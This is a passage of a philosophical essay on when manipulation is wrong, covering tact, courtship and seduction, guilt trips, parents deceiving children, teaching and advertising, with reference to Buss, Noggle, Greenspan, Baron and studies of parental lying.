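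The second row contains a real moral disagreement, and the Mistake Account seems closer to the truth about it. Irving can't foresee everything Tonya will do with a false belief about herself. She might, for example, tell the same jokes at a job interview on Monday. That is a reason, though a very weak one, to prefer an honest way of cheering her up, and he had one because the Iceland story really was good. This reason is based on the effects false beliefs tend to have on people, so a defender of the neutral view could accept it and still deny that manipulation is bad in itself. But the defender would then also have to accept that there is nearly always some reason against manipulation that works through mistakes, which is most of what Noggle's theory implies.

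Noggle responds that if we adopt a neutral definition like Cohen's, which counts harmless tact as manipulation along with what Iago does, we still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. He also thinks a neutral definition leaves out the criticism that people usually intend when they call an influence manipulation.

Cohen, who like Wood prefers a descriptive concept of manipulation, has an answer to the second point. If the word has a bad reputation because we think too much about Iago, we shouldn't build that reputation into its meaning.

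Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, distinguishes two standards for choosing between definitions. On the narrow standard, a good definition covers all and only the cases of manipulation. On the broad standard, the effects of using the definition, for example to write rules or design products, also matter. A concept of manipulation that includes putting guests at ease may be useful for studying how people get along, but it would be a poor basis for a prohibition because enforcers would first have to separate the harmless cases from the rest.

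### How ordinary people use the word

Cohen and Noggle both appeal to what we would naturally call manipulation, which experiments could help determine. Klenk wrote in 2024 that researchers had only begun to study how people identify manipulation.

In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) combined the results of five studies to find out why some consumers are convinced that marketers manipulate them even when no persuasion is going on. They found that people who were more motivated to make sense of their surroundings noticed persuasion more often where it existed, but also saw it where it didn't. People who were better at making sense of things had more accurate beliefs.

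This matters for arguments that rely on examples, because whether someone sees manipulation in a case may depend partly on how suspicious they are, and philosophers who have spent years on the subject are probably not typical. It doesn't show which philosopher is right about tact, because the false alarms concerned situations where nobody was trying to persuade anyone, while Irving was trying to influence his guest.

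The first experiment in Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* confirmed earlier findings that people hold someone less responsible for an act if another person manipulated her into it. This fits the idea that a manipulator takes over some of his target's agency, but the findings concern how much to blame the target, and we could excuse her completely without knowing whether the manipulator had wronged her.

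A more direct test would be to describe the dinner, the feeble jokes and the camping trip to people who have read no philosophy. Researchers could ask one group whether anyone in the story manipulated anyone, and a separate group whether anyone did anything even slightly wrong, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second. If most people said that Irving manipulated Tonya by asking about Iceland, and hardly anyone thought he did anything wrong, Cohen would have good evidence that the ordinary concept is neutral. If most people denied that Irving manipulated her, Cohen's claim that manipulation makes social life easier would depend on using the word more broadly than they do.

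## Flirting, charm and guilt trips

People who flirt rarely say so, and they may laugh a little too readily or not mention how often they have checked their phone. Much of this is manipulation on the broader definitions, and Cohen would add that it eases an awkward first meeting. The philosopher Sarah Buss thinks courtship also counts against the popular view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines the target's autonomy, her ability to govern her own life.

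### Sarah Buss on courtship

Buss's (2005) argument has two parts. The first is that manipulation usually leaves the choice to the target. A man who feigns indifference to make a woman more interested is relying on her to decide for herself that she wants to see him again. Martin and Strudler (2012) set out the reasoning in *Much Ado About Truth*. You act autonomously if you choose what seems justified to you in your circumstances. Someone who deceives you changes what you believe about those circumstances, but you still choose what seems justified to you. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

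In the second part, Buss denies that an autonomous person would have to object to all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, quotes her description of how many courtships start, with a "self-conscious side-glance" followed by feigned indifference, moonlit walks and carefully chosen music. Buss finds it highly plausible that most mutual love requires some deception about one's intentions and character. If so, anyone who hopes to fall in love has a reason to put up with some manipulation.

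Buss argues that when we ought not to manipulate people, the reason has little to do with autonomy. She does not conclude that lovers may manipulate as they like. Someone could accept her argument and still think that manipulation is pro tanto wrong on other grounds.

The first part is too hasty, because a choice is worth much less if somebody has misled you about what you are choosing between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that false beliefs may leave your values and reasoning intact but still make it harder to get what you want, which is plausibly a loss of one kind of autonomy. Martin and Strudler press the objection with an example that Buss herself discusses, from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes gets Cordelia to fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and their future, and then leaves her. Cordelia believes she is freely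 committing herself to a man who loves her, but Johannes does not love her.

Not every mistake has this effect. Columbus was wrong about what he would find across the Atlantic, but he knew he might be, and Martin and Strudler think he chose autonomously to sail. On their view, the deeper your factual error, the less your choice expresses your autonomy, unless the error is your own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Love is always something of a gamble, but Cordelia was hoping for love and didn't know that Johannes wanted only a night in bed, so she didn't understand the gamble she was taking.

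This explains why Cordelia's choice was less her own than she thought. But it doesn't explain why Johannes wronged her, since she could have made the same mistake by misreading an honest man's manner. Martin and Strudler explain the wrong by saying that Johannes courted her trust and then betrayed it. Because she trusted him, she relied on him to tell her the truth about himself.

The encyclopedia suggests, against the second part of Buss's argument, that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept may not be the wrongful kind. Cordelia could welcome the moonlit walks and still object to the fraud. This seems right, but it requires a way to tell the two kinds apart that doesn't depend on our already thinking one of them innocent.

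Martin and Strudler describe a soldier coming home from Iraq who asks you to get her husband to the airport without telling him why, so you invent an errand. They argue that you don't violate his autonomy if you reasonably see yourself as acting for his sake, you aren't correcting some defect in him, and you are seeking a good that he will share and that depends on the deception. The friends of Beatrice and Benedick in *Much Ado About Nothing* also pass this test when they let each of the two overhear a staged conversation about how desperately the other is in love.

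A suitor has more trouble passing this test than a friend does, because he must believe that he himself is good for the other person. Martin and Strudler concede that this is a kind of conceit. It is forgivable in a man who hopes the woman will get to know him. Johannes doesn't have even that excuse, since he planned to disappear before she could.

### Attraction that works out of sight

Eric Cave distinguishes a person's concerns, which are her conscious attitudes in favour of things, from motives that operate without her awareness, and he worries about influence that works through those motives. In one of his examples, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a companion. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers his companion's buried compulsion to check the stove, to make sure they miss the opening.

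In *Unsavory Seduction* (2009), Cave applies this idea to sex. He criticizes seducers who make an unwilling person willing by bypassing her concerns and changing her motives. Tillman explains that Cave objects to this because it interferes with her capacity to manage her own motives, and that he doesn't think it matters much if she ends up better at managing them. Cave considers such seduction pro tanto wrong, not absolutely wrong. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, he argues that even people who consider sex morally unproblematic as long as nobody uses force or fraud or takes advantage of another's desperation should find some seduction wrong.

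Cave and Buss disagree less than they seem to, because Cave regards courtship as innocuous. It is hard to explain why it is innocuous, since people are often unaware of what attracts them. Few could say, for example, what draws them to a particular voice. In *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower*, Adrien Barton distinguishes tactics that deplete a person's willpower from tactics that only strengthen or weaken her desires. Tillman quotes Barton's comparison of seduction to a magic show, which many of us would enjoy less if we knew how the tricks worked.

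Willpower seems a better place to draw the line than awareness. If Tonya is drawn to Irving for reasons she can't name, she can still decide to go home. But if it is three in the morning and he has asked her eleven times, she may give in because she is tired of saying no. The philosopher Sarah Conly describes seduction in general as weakness of will that someone else induces. Her description fits Irving's eleventh request, but it is too broad because it also covers the moonlit walk, which needn't weaken Tonya's will.

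In *Sex under pressure*, Scott Anderson remarks that sexual pressure can seem trivial beside physical force, which is one reason he thinks it needs its own ethical account. In *Boorish Sexual Pressuring and Significant Moral Risk*, Cave looks at pestering, wheedling and small deceits between people who don't know each other well. He argues that these always impose a morally problematic risk on the person under pressure, and that the risk is sometimes enough to make them wrong on balance. Part of the risk presumably comes from ignorance, since someone pressuring a near-stranger can't tell what she has been through or how hard she finds it to refuse.

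Tillman defends seduction at more length. He thinks it can be ethical if the seducer engages desires the other person already has, leaves it open whether the two of them want the same thing, and cares about her welfare. The seducer may then heighten her excitement or remove inhibitions that do her no good. Requiring him to work with her existing desires is sensible, but letting him remove her inhibitions is risky, because a man who wants to sleep with someone is badly placed to judge which of her hesitations are good for her. Tillman accepts that inhibitions are hard to identify and urges seducers to take great care, but it would be safer for them to ask her.

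### When flirting becomes undermining

Suppose Irving meets Tonya at a wedding. He teases her about her dancing and tells her, truthfully, that he likes her laugh. When she messages him the next day, he reads it within a minute, is delighted, and waits two days to reply. Most people would see nothing wrong with any of this. But suppose that on their first date he tells her it was brave to wear that colour, and that most men wouldn't put up with someone so opinionated. He hopes she will feel lucky to have his attention. People call this "negging".

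The difference is that the negging damages the judgment Tonya would use to decide whether she wants Irving. She may start to see his disapproval as a fact about her own worth, and the encyclopedia adds that negging may leave a target more vulnerable to further manipulation. After the teasing and the two-day wait, she can judge as well as ever whether she wants him, and within a few weeks she will know how keen he is. Secrecy doesn't explain the difference, because Irving keeps quiet about his purpose each time. Falsehood doesn't explain it either, because the wait gives Tonya a false idea of how keen he is, while the negging remark that she is opinionated may be true.

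We can test this by varying the examples. If Irving pays Tonya only sincere compliments but hides the fact that he is married, his flirting is wrong because she can't judge what he is offering her. If they are old friends who have insulted each other for years, the remark about the colour is harmless because she knows what he means and can answer in kind. Feigned indifference can also become wrong. A man who is warm one week and cold the next for a year may keep his girlfriend too anxious to ask whether she is happy with him. In each case, the verdict depends on whether the woman can still find out what she is getting into and turn it down.

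### What the relationship allows

People also use charm outside courtship. Suppose Irving flirts with his coworker Tonya all week so that she will take his Saturday shift. He says nothing to undermine her confidence, but she can reasonably be annoyed when she finds out why he was flirting.

Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) explains Tonya's annoyance well. Greenspan thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is because the manipulator sets unfair terms of social exchange, which she compares to price-fixing. We let other people's reactions influence our decisions, usually without thinking about it, and a manipulator takes more than a fair share of control over that influence. Tonya gave up her Saturday partly because Irving seemed to like her. On a date, she would have known to ask herself why he was flirting.

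What is fair depends on the relationship. A friend trying to cheer you up may keep turning the conversation to the good things in your life without telling you why. A teacher may show more enthusiasm for her subject than she feels and pass over problems that would put off a beginner. Greenspan thinks we give people in these roles some licence to manage our feelings. She illustrates the limits of that licence with Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens. That doesn't entitle his crew to mutiny. She is also more lenient toward people who can't act openly, such as an employee who gets a good idea adopted by letting her boss believe it was his.

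Greenspan thinks you can still have a complaint about a tactic after you have seen through it. She describes a visibly agitated colleague who brings you serious administrative questions just before you have to teach. After a while you learn to put him off, but his agitation is still catching, and he still distracts you with things that have nothing to do with the question.

One objection to Greenspan's view is that a relationship can have bad terms. A husband who has got his way by sulking for twenty years might say that this is how his marriage works. Greenspan can reply that the terms have to be fair as well as familiar. That is a good reply, but it means that whether manipulation is wrong depends mostly on fairness. The relationship mainly settles what the two people may reasonably expect from each other.

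Marcia Baron looks at the manipulator's character instead. *Manipulativeness* (2003) uses Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. A manipulative person goes too far in trying to influence others, whether in how often he tries, the methods he uses, whom he picks, or what he wants from them. The opposite vice is failing to influence people when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. The encyclopedia objects that this account can't distinguish manipulation from other kinds of excessive influence, such as coercion or arguing, however rationally, with someone who has asked you to stop.

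That is a problem for Baron's account as a definition, but much less of one as moral advice. Suppose Irving sees Tonya furiously writing a resignation letter late at night. He knows she will regret it in the morning, but says nothing because it is her life. He hasn't manipulated her, but he has been a poor friend, and a theory that only warns against influencing people too much would miss this. Baron's view also makes sense of habits. Coaxing a friend to a party once a year doesn't make someone manipulative, but always using tactics to get a lift instead of simply asking does, even if no single occasion would be worth complaining about.

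### Deserved guilt, inflated guilt and blackmail

Suppose Tonya promised to help Irving move house and went to the beach instead. He tells her he waited two hours with the van and then had to ask a neighbour to help with the sofa. She feels guilty, as she should. If Irving only tells her what happened, this is a complaint and hardly a guilt trip. She can answer it, perhaps by pointing out that he gave her the wrong date.

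It becomes a guilt trip if Irving falsely adds that he hurt his back, or if he is still sighing about the sofa three months later. In either case, he is trying to make Tonya feel guiltier than a broken promise warrants. Sometimes the guilt has no basis at all, as when Tonya never promised anything and Irving tells her that a real friend would have offered.

Guilt can be a means of manipulation even when it fits what the person did. Suppose Irving asks Tonya for a loan of $2,000 while she is apologising to him. She owes him the apology, and perhaps a Saturday spent unpacking boxes, but she doesn't owe him a loan. He is relying on her guilt to make it hard for her to refuse. Greenspan points out that manipulators can exploit almost any virtue in this way, including politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility. Conscientious people are therefore easier to manipulate with guilt than callous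 ones. To judge a guilt trip, we have to ask whether the guilt fits what the person did and whether the request has anything to do with making amends.

Emotional blackmail doesn't have to involve guilt. If Irving tells Tonya that he won't speak to her again if she spends New Year with her cousins, he is attaching a penalty to her refusal. But people are entitled to say when something would hurt them, and even to end a friendship over it. Suppose Tonya is marrying a man who once swindled Irving, and Irving says he couldn't bear to come to the wedding. This also puts pressure on her, but he would stay away even if he knew it wouldn't change her plans, so he is telling her something true about himself that she may want to know. In the New Year case, he has chosen the silence because he expects it to change her mind. That makes it a threat, and a serious one if she has just moved to a new city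 and he is her only friend there.

People often don't know which of these they are doing. Someone who says "I'd be too upset to come" may not have asked himself whether he would still be upset if nobody was watching.

### Joan's presents

Kate Manne describes a well-known case of manipulation that the manipulator may not be aware of. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. It seems plausible that the presents are an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, and also that Joan has no conscious intention of doing so and would be hurt if someone suggested it. Manne even says that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

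Baron reached a similar view in 2014. She thinks a person is manipulative if she aims to get someone to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it, even if she is unaware of that aim. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can reply that Joan is only being awkwardly generous. The issue also matters for companion chatbots, whose makers may not have planned everything that keeps a user talking.

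Joan's later behaviour would be good evidence of why she gives the presents. Suppose she sends a $600 coat to a niece who sent her a Christmas card, and the niece rings to say that she loves it but that such expensive presents make her feel guilty. It is easier to believe that Joan never meant to cause guilt if she is dismayed and sends a book the next year than if she says she only wishes she saw more of her niece and sends an expensive watch.

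Either way, the niece has something to complain about. She can't easily refuse a present, and she can't say that it makes her feel indebted without seeming ungrateful. Greenspan describes a boss who creates the same problem. He hands out unpleasant jobs as though they were favours, because he could have given his staff worse ones, and this makes it awkward for them to object. But Joan deserves less blame than someone who planned it, at least until her niece has told her how it feels.

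### Evidence from close relationships

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle says that much of the wrong people commonly do to each other, especially to friends and loved ones, is manipulation. Ordinary people who would never steal from a friend will still manipulate one. Psychologists have studied some of the ways they do this.

The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues asked people how they got someone close to them to do something, or to stop doing it. In *Tactics of Manipulation* (1987), they sorted the answers into six types: charm, reason, coercion, the silent treatment, regression (such as whining or sulking) and debasement (such as acting humble). People used charm more to get someone to start doing something, and coercion and the silent treatment more to get someone to stop. Since the list includes reason, the study doesn't measure how often people manipulate each other in the philosophers'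 sense.

In a 1994 review of research on guilt, Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton concluded that guilt arises mainly in close relationships, where it leads people to treat their partners well and helps the less powerful partner get her way. This gives some support to Greenspan's leniency toward people who can't act openly, though it doesn't show that the weaker partner is usually in the right.

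Nickola Overall and colleagues (2014) studied couples in which one partner was anxious about being loved. During conflicts, anxious people tended to exaggerate how hurt they were, and their partners felt guilty. The guilt reassured the anxious partner but made the other less satisfied with the relationship. That is a reason to avoid exaggerating hurt even when it works, but it doesn't prove that doing so is wrong, because a fair complaint can also make someone less satisfied. Whether an anxious woman wronged her boyfriend depends on what he had done and how guilty he ought to have felt, and a questionnaire can't settle the second question.

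A tactic also isn't permissible just because it is common. But researchers could gather evidence on Sarah Buss's claim that most romantic love needs some deception by comparing couples who began with feigned indifference with couples who were frank from the first week. If the frank couples fell in love just as often, people would have less reason to accept manipulation for the sake of love, though couples who both enjoyed the pretence would still have done nothing wrong.

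## Parents manipulating children

Parents manipulate two-year-olds every day and hardly anyone objects, even though a two-year-old can't complain or find other company, as an adult can when she dislikes how a friend treats her. For example, a mother might pretend that a spoon is an aeroplane to get her son to eat, but doing the same to her husband would insult him.

Whether parents may manipulate their children is hard to judge, partly because children may not yet respond to good reasons. Explaining ear infections to a toddler, for example, won't get her to swallow bitter medicine. Parents also have an authority that friends and lovers lack, such as the right to decide when a child goes to bed. And the way parents influence a child affects how well she will later think and choose for herself, so they can damage an ability she has barely begun to develop.

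Parents who manipulate a child can defend it by arguing that the child lacks the capacity that manipulation violates, that their duty of care outweighs the wrong, or that the child will approve as an adult. Suppose Tonya has three children. Max is two and spits out the antibiotic he needs. Ella is eight, and her best friend keeps daring her to steal sweets. Nina is sixteen and has new friends whom Tonya can't stand.

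### What parental authority covers

Noggle, in *Special Agents*, asks why parents may order children about in a way that would be oppressive between adults. A common answer is that parents, like doctors or lawyers, are fiduciaries who supply abilities that the person they serve lacks. Noggle thinks this is right but incomplete, because a child can't ignore or replace her parents the way a patient can ignore or replace her doctor. A general lack of mental ability can't explain parents' authority either, because parents keep it over teenagers who reason better than some adults.

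Noggle argues that children can't yet plan for the people they will become. A child's concerns change so quickly that her future self is a stranger to her, whereas an adult's deepest values change slowly enough for her to look after her future self. Parents therefore supply what he calls "prudence by proxy" until the child can plan for herself. They also have to teach her to treat others decently and give her some initial values to choose by. As she grows up, they should stop directing her and veto only disastrous choices.

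Noggle defends open authority, which doesn't automatically include permission to trick anyone. In one way, that authority makes trickery harder to justify, because a parent has an open alternative. Irving wanted to keep Tonya away from her violent partner but had no right to order her to stay, whereas a parent can say, "You're not going to the party." The child may be furious, but she knows who made the decision and can argue with it. If her mother falsely tells her that the party has been cancelled, she doesn't know there is a decision to argue with.

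### When the child cannot yet reason about it

If manipulation is wrong because it interferes with someone's reasoning, manipulating someone who cannot reason seems harmless. On this view, Max is too young for the presumption against manipulation to apply, and Tonya owes him no apology for hiding the antibiotic in yoghurt.

*Benign Manipulation in Education* (Inon, 2022) describes a real couple who lived a mile from their small son's grandparents and used to take a long route home so that he would fall asleep. Nobody can argue a toddler into sleeping, and it is hard to see how the drive wronged him. But at two and a half he asked why the drive to his grandparents' house was so quick and the drive home so long. He had started looking for reasons, so his parents could no longer rely on his inability to do so.

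Even with Max, the defence covers only what he can't reason about, such as how a bad taste compares with an infection. He can still learn that his mother sometimes puts nasty things in yoghurt. The defence also doesn't excuse frightening him. If Tonya says she will leave him at the clinic unless he swallows, he will be terrified, however little autonomy he has.

Ella can understand why shopkeepers mind theft and how a friend can get her into trouble. She may underestimate the trouble, but so do plenty of adults, and they still have a claim not to be manipulated. The defence hardly applies to Nina, because she can think perfectly well about her friends, even if she may be wrong about them.

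### When the duty of care outweighs the wrong

Irving chose to help Tonya, but parents have a duty to look after their children, and that duty strengthens the case for manipulating a child for the child's own benefit. The manipulation still has to be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. Tonya should first offer Max some jam after the medicine, since he can understand that bargain. If he refuses, the honest alternative to the yoghurt may be to hold him down and squirt the antibiotic into his cheek, which most parents would reasonably think less kind.

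Tonya could end Ella's friendship with the other girl by telling Ella, falsely, that the girl laughs at her behind her back. But Tonya could also forbid the trips to the shop, or invite the girl home and keep an eye on them both. Her authority makes the lie unnecessary, and the lie would be unfair to the other girl too. Signing Ella up for swimming two afternoons a week without mentioning the friend would be much milder. If Ella likes swimming, Tonya could later admit her other motive with little embarrassment.

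Orders work less well on a sixteen-year-old like Nina than on a younger child, so manipulation may be the only thing that works. It is also harder to justify, because Nina's friends are now largely her own business. If they are merely rude and lazy, her mother, Tonya, may say so, but the harm is too small to justify tricking her. If Nina is about to get into a car with a drunk driver, Tonya may phone her and pretend that Nina's grandmother has had a fall. Tonya should tell her the truth in the morning, and the emergency doesn't entitle Tonya to manage the friendship by deceit for the next year.

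Parents are also tempted to believe they are acting out of care when they are acting mostly for convenience. *The honest truth about lying parents* (2025) draws on interviews with 40 Dutch caregivers and sorts their lies into 11 types. Some lies protected the parents' privacy or made them look like better parents, and others came from feeling overwhelmed. An exhausted father who falsely says the playground is closed deserves sympathy, but he can't claim that his duty to the child required the lie.

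### "You'll thank me one day"

If the grown child would approve of what her parents did, perhaps that later approval counts as something like permission. This reasoning works well in Max's case, since nearly everyone is glad to have had an infection treated. Noggle borrows John Rawls's idea of choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what you will value. Parents who don't know what their child will care about should secure things that are useful in almost any life, such as opportunities and skills. Good health is surely one of these things, but the absence of a particular friend isn't.

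Suppose a mother ends her eight-year-old daughter Ella's closest friendship by lying about the friend, to keep Ella from becoming a thief. At thirty, Ella may be glad that she didn't become a thief and still mind the lie, because approving of a result doesn't mean approving of the method. It is also unclear whether the adult's approval or the child's should count. Dailey and Rosenbury (2018) object to treating children's lives as merely a stage on the way to adulthood. Losing a best friend is a serious loss to an eight-year-old, and a woman who barely remembers the friend is in a poor position to forgive it on the child's behalf.

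A worse problem is that manipulation can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Suppose Tonya spends several years convincing her daughter Nina that Nina is a hopeless judge of people, and picks Nina's friends for her. At thirty, Nina thanks her for it. Nina's gratitude is no evidence that Tonya acted well, because Tonya had already undermined the judgment Nina would need to disagree. Noggle's account suggests a limit, since it allows parents to pass on their own values as a starting point, but not to make a child unable to question those values or to deny her the skills of critical thought.

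Nina is sixteen, so Tonya can ask her now instead of guessing whether she would mind being tricked about her friends. If Nina says she would hate it, a prediction that she will change her mind is a weak reason to trick her.

### Manipulation in teaching

Teachers face much the same question as parents, apart from their special professional duties. Vance Kasten discussed it in *Manipulation and Teaching* (1980), which defines manipulation as causing someone, by misleading them, to do a different kind of thing from what they meant to do.

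This definition fits a lesson in Rousseau's *Emile*, which Inon discusses. Emile asks what use astronomy is. The next morning his tutor takes him for a walk and pretends that they are lost. Emile cries from hunger and tiredness, not knowing that they are just outside the town. The tutor then helps him use the position of the sun to find the way home. Emile meant to go for a walk and did not know that he was going to a lesson.

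Inon assesses well-meant manipulation by its consequences, its effect on both people's understanding, and whether it breaches trust. Emile's lesson does well on understanding, because he learns something true and has a good reason to believe it. It does worse on trust, because if Emile finds out that his tutor knew the way home all along and watched him cry, he may doubt the tutor in a real emergency.

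Inon became interested in the subject as a new teacher, when he noticed that he was telling students he was sure they could do things even when he wasn't. Such encouragement is kindly meant, but a student who then fails may decide he must be stupid, since his teacher was so certain. It also gives the next student, who really can do it, less reason to believe the teacher. Saying "Try the second part first, it's easier" is honest and probably more useful.

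Kasten's definition is hard to apply to the youngest children. The boy in the car had no plan to stay awake, so his parents didn't get him to do something other than what he intended. Calling the long drive manipulation requires a broader definition, like Inon's, which includes any influence that fails to track reasons.

### Honesty in proportion to understanding

All three defences start from children's limitations. One can instead start from their abilities, and argue that parents owe them honesty in proportion to their understanding. In *Circumscribed Autonomy*, LaFollette (1998) takes seriously the idea that parents should respect children's autonomy, though he says many people find it laughable. He opens with a passage in which a growing child acquires responsibilities because taking them on is necessary for his growth, not because he has suddenly gained free will.

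Children plausibly learn to respond to reasons partly by hearing ones they only half understand. A mother who waits until her daughter is fully rational before being honest with her may wait longer than she needs to, because the girl has had no practice responding to reasons.

Being honest with children doesn't require telling them everything. Tonya can tell Max that the medicine is yucky and that juice comes next. She can tell Ella that she won't allow stealing, and why. She should tell Nina what actually worries her and give her a chance to respond. A teacher who tells a ten-year-old that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees leaves out triangles on curved surfaces, but she has told him as much of the truth as he can use.

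It also does not rule out pretending, since Max can enjoy the aeroplane without believing in it. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) mentions a mother who told her young child that she had eyes in the back of her head. She said the child later recognised this as a metaphor.

This approach handles Ella's and Nina's cases better than any of the three defences because it explains why the same lie is worse when told to a sixteen-year-old than to an eight-year-old. Max's case is harder for it on the night he refuses the jam, the juice and the syringe. A defender of the approach can allow the yoghurt then, but only by accepting that the duty of care sometimes outweighs honesty.

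### Research on parents who lie

Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013), in *Instrumental lying by parents in the US and China*, asked parents which lies they had told to make their children comply. According to The UCSD Guardian's *Study Shows Chinese Parents Lie to Their Children More* (2013), 84% of the 114 American parents and 98% of the 85 Chinese parents had told such lies. The most common lie in both countries was a threat to leave the child alone in public, according to TIME's *Parents in U.S. and China Both Lie to Their Kids, Study Says*.

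The Psychologist noted that the American parents were more highly educated, so culture may not explain the difference, and that the study relied on parents' own reports. The percentages also include parents who had told only one such lie. Setoh and colleagues describe another study in which 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said their parents had done so often.

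Many of these parents disapprove of lying. In *Lying Discrepancies in Parenting*, a survey of 348 parents, 96.6% reported at least one mismatch between what they believed about lying, what they did and what they taught. Children may notice such mismatches. McGill University's *Experts* (2026) describes a study in which 127 children aged 5 to 12 judged parents in stories. When a parent's words and actions conflicted, the children gave more weight to the actions.

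It is much harder to find out whether the lies do lasting harm. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* (Santos, Zanette and colleagues, 2017) asked 50 female undergraduates which lies they remembered their parents telling them as children. Those who remembered more kinds of lies also lied more to their parents as adults. *Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes* (Setoh, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 379 young men and women in Singapore, who remembered an average of about six of the 16 lies listed. The correlation between the number of lies they remembered and how much they lied to their parents was 0.18, so remembered lies accounted for about 3% of the variation.

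Setoh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset on childhood exposure to parenting by lying*, give the correlations for each kind of lie.

| What the lie was about | Example | Correlation with lying to parents as an adult | Correlation with aggression and rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving or staying | "I will leave you here by yourself" | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Misbehaviour | "I will call the police" | 0.17 | 0.20 |
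| Eating | "There's no more candy in the house" | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Spending money | "I did not bring money with me today" | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The top two rows contain most of the frightening threats, including one to throw the child into the ocean. Perhaps fear does more damage than falsehood, which would give parents a reason to avoid frightening threats even when they are sincere. But the differences are small, and each row mixes several lies.

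None of these correlations shows that lying to children causes problems later. People who get on badly with their parents may remember more lies, and children who misbehave may lead their parents to threaten them more. Each participant also reported both the lies and the problems, which can make the link between them look stronger than it is.

*Parenting by lying and children's lying to parents* (Low, Kyeong and Setoh, 2023) avoided some of these problems by surveying both parents and children in 564 pairs, with the children aged 11 or 12. The correlation between parents' lies to gain compliance and children's own lies was 0.34 when the children reported both, but 0.16 when the parents reported how much the children lied. For parents' white lies, such as praise for bad piano playing, it fell from 0.33 to 0.06. Some of this drop is expected because parents don't catch every lie, but it suggests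 that studies with a single informant exaggerate the link.

Among the 311 families with data on harsh parenting, such as shouting and physical punishment, the link remained after the researchers accounted for that harshness. Other differences between families could still explain the link. *Parental lying and parental control*, a survey of 308 Dutch parents, found that lying to gain compliance was associated with controlling parenting in a way that other lies were not, so a child who lies to a controlling mother may be reacting to the control.

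Roza, Lucieer and colleagues (2024), in *Parental lying to children*, reviewed 23 papers and found that researchers had mostly looked for harm, using narrow measures. They called for experiments and for studies that follow children over time. Both kinds of research have begun. *Observed Parental Lying and Prospective Associations with Child Lying* studies a cohort of 801 using observed lies instead of remembered ones, and CORDIS describes the first experiment on whether a parent's lie makes a child more likely to lie. Setoh and colleagues also suggest helping parents to lie less and testing whether their children do better. If those children became more honest than a comparison group, that would be much stronger evidence of an effect than adults' memories of lies such as a threat to call the police.

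## Advertising and sales

A company that advertises yoghurt is thinking mainly of its sales, whereas a parent who hides medicine in yoghurt is usually thinking of the child. The company also has no duty to decide what its customers should eat. Philosophers who ask whether advertising is manipulative mostly set aside ads that give accurate information, such as prices or ingredients, and argue about ads that work in other ways, such as by showing good-looking young people laughing over bottles of Coca-Cola.

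### Where desires come from

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a rich society can't justify making more goods by saying that people want them if its producers create the wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) compared the consumer to a man who cultivates demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash, and then struggles to satisfy it. He pointed out that a hungry man never has to be told that he needs food. His argument depends on the premise that a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.

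Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that hardly any wants originate with us in this sense. Nobody would want novels if novelists hadn't written some, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Galbraith could still say that a want is weak evidence of a need when the seller paid to create it. But that argument is about how much an economy should produce, and it doesn't show that an advertiser has wronged anybody.

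Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, argued that advertising does not inherently or often violate consumers' autonomy. His main premise is that a desire is your own if you accept it on reflection, wherever it came from. He accepts most of the desires ads give him, and he keeps buying the same products without regret. He also thinks an advertiser controls a buyer only if the advertiser brings about every condition needed for the purchase, which a soft drink commercial can't do because it can't make anyone thirsty.

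Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, answered that it also matters how a desire was formed. Many of us want not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason. If an ad makes you want a Coke by linking it to an unconscious longing for youth, your desire for the Coke conflicts with that wish, even if you enjoy the drink. You also can't weigh a reason that you don't know you have. Crisp also argued that you can control someone's action without creating every condition of it. He imagined an evil genius who controls a man, making him dance a jig, by exploiting a desire the man already had.

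Crisp has the better argument about control, but his case against advertising needs ads to work through desires that we are unaware of. The most famous evidence that they do was a hoax, a story that cinemagoers in New Jersey bought more popcorn after a message flashed on the screen too briefly to notice. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, reports that nobody ever replicated the result. Most people who see the laughing Coke drinkers could say roughly what the ad is meant to do.

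Tom Beauchamp argued in 1984 that non-informational advertising can be manipulative. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence in 1997 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, granted that some advertising is manipulative but thought that its critics vastly overestimate its power. They could both be right, because Beauchamp's view requires only that some ads shape desires by means other than reasons, while Phillips's requires that our desires come mostly from sources other than advertising.

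In 1989, Richard Lippke pointed out another weakness in Arrington's test. If decades of advertising have taught us that buying things makes us happy, we are likely to approve of our desire to buy them. Aylsworth therefore asks instead whether a person would have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it. In one of his examples, a social media site plays on Maya's unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. In another, Ricardo tells a site that he wants to read a wider range of views, and it gets him to do so by subtly suggesting that this will make him sexier. Maya would object if she found out, but Ricardo might not, because the site was serving a goal he had chosen. Aylsworth thinks most manipulative advertising today fails the test, since few people would agree to have desires planted in them for somebody else's profit.

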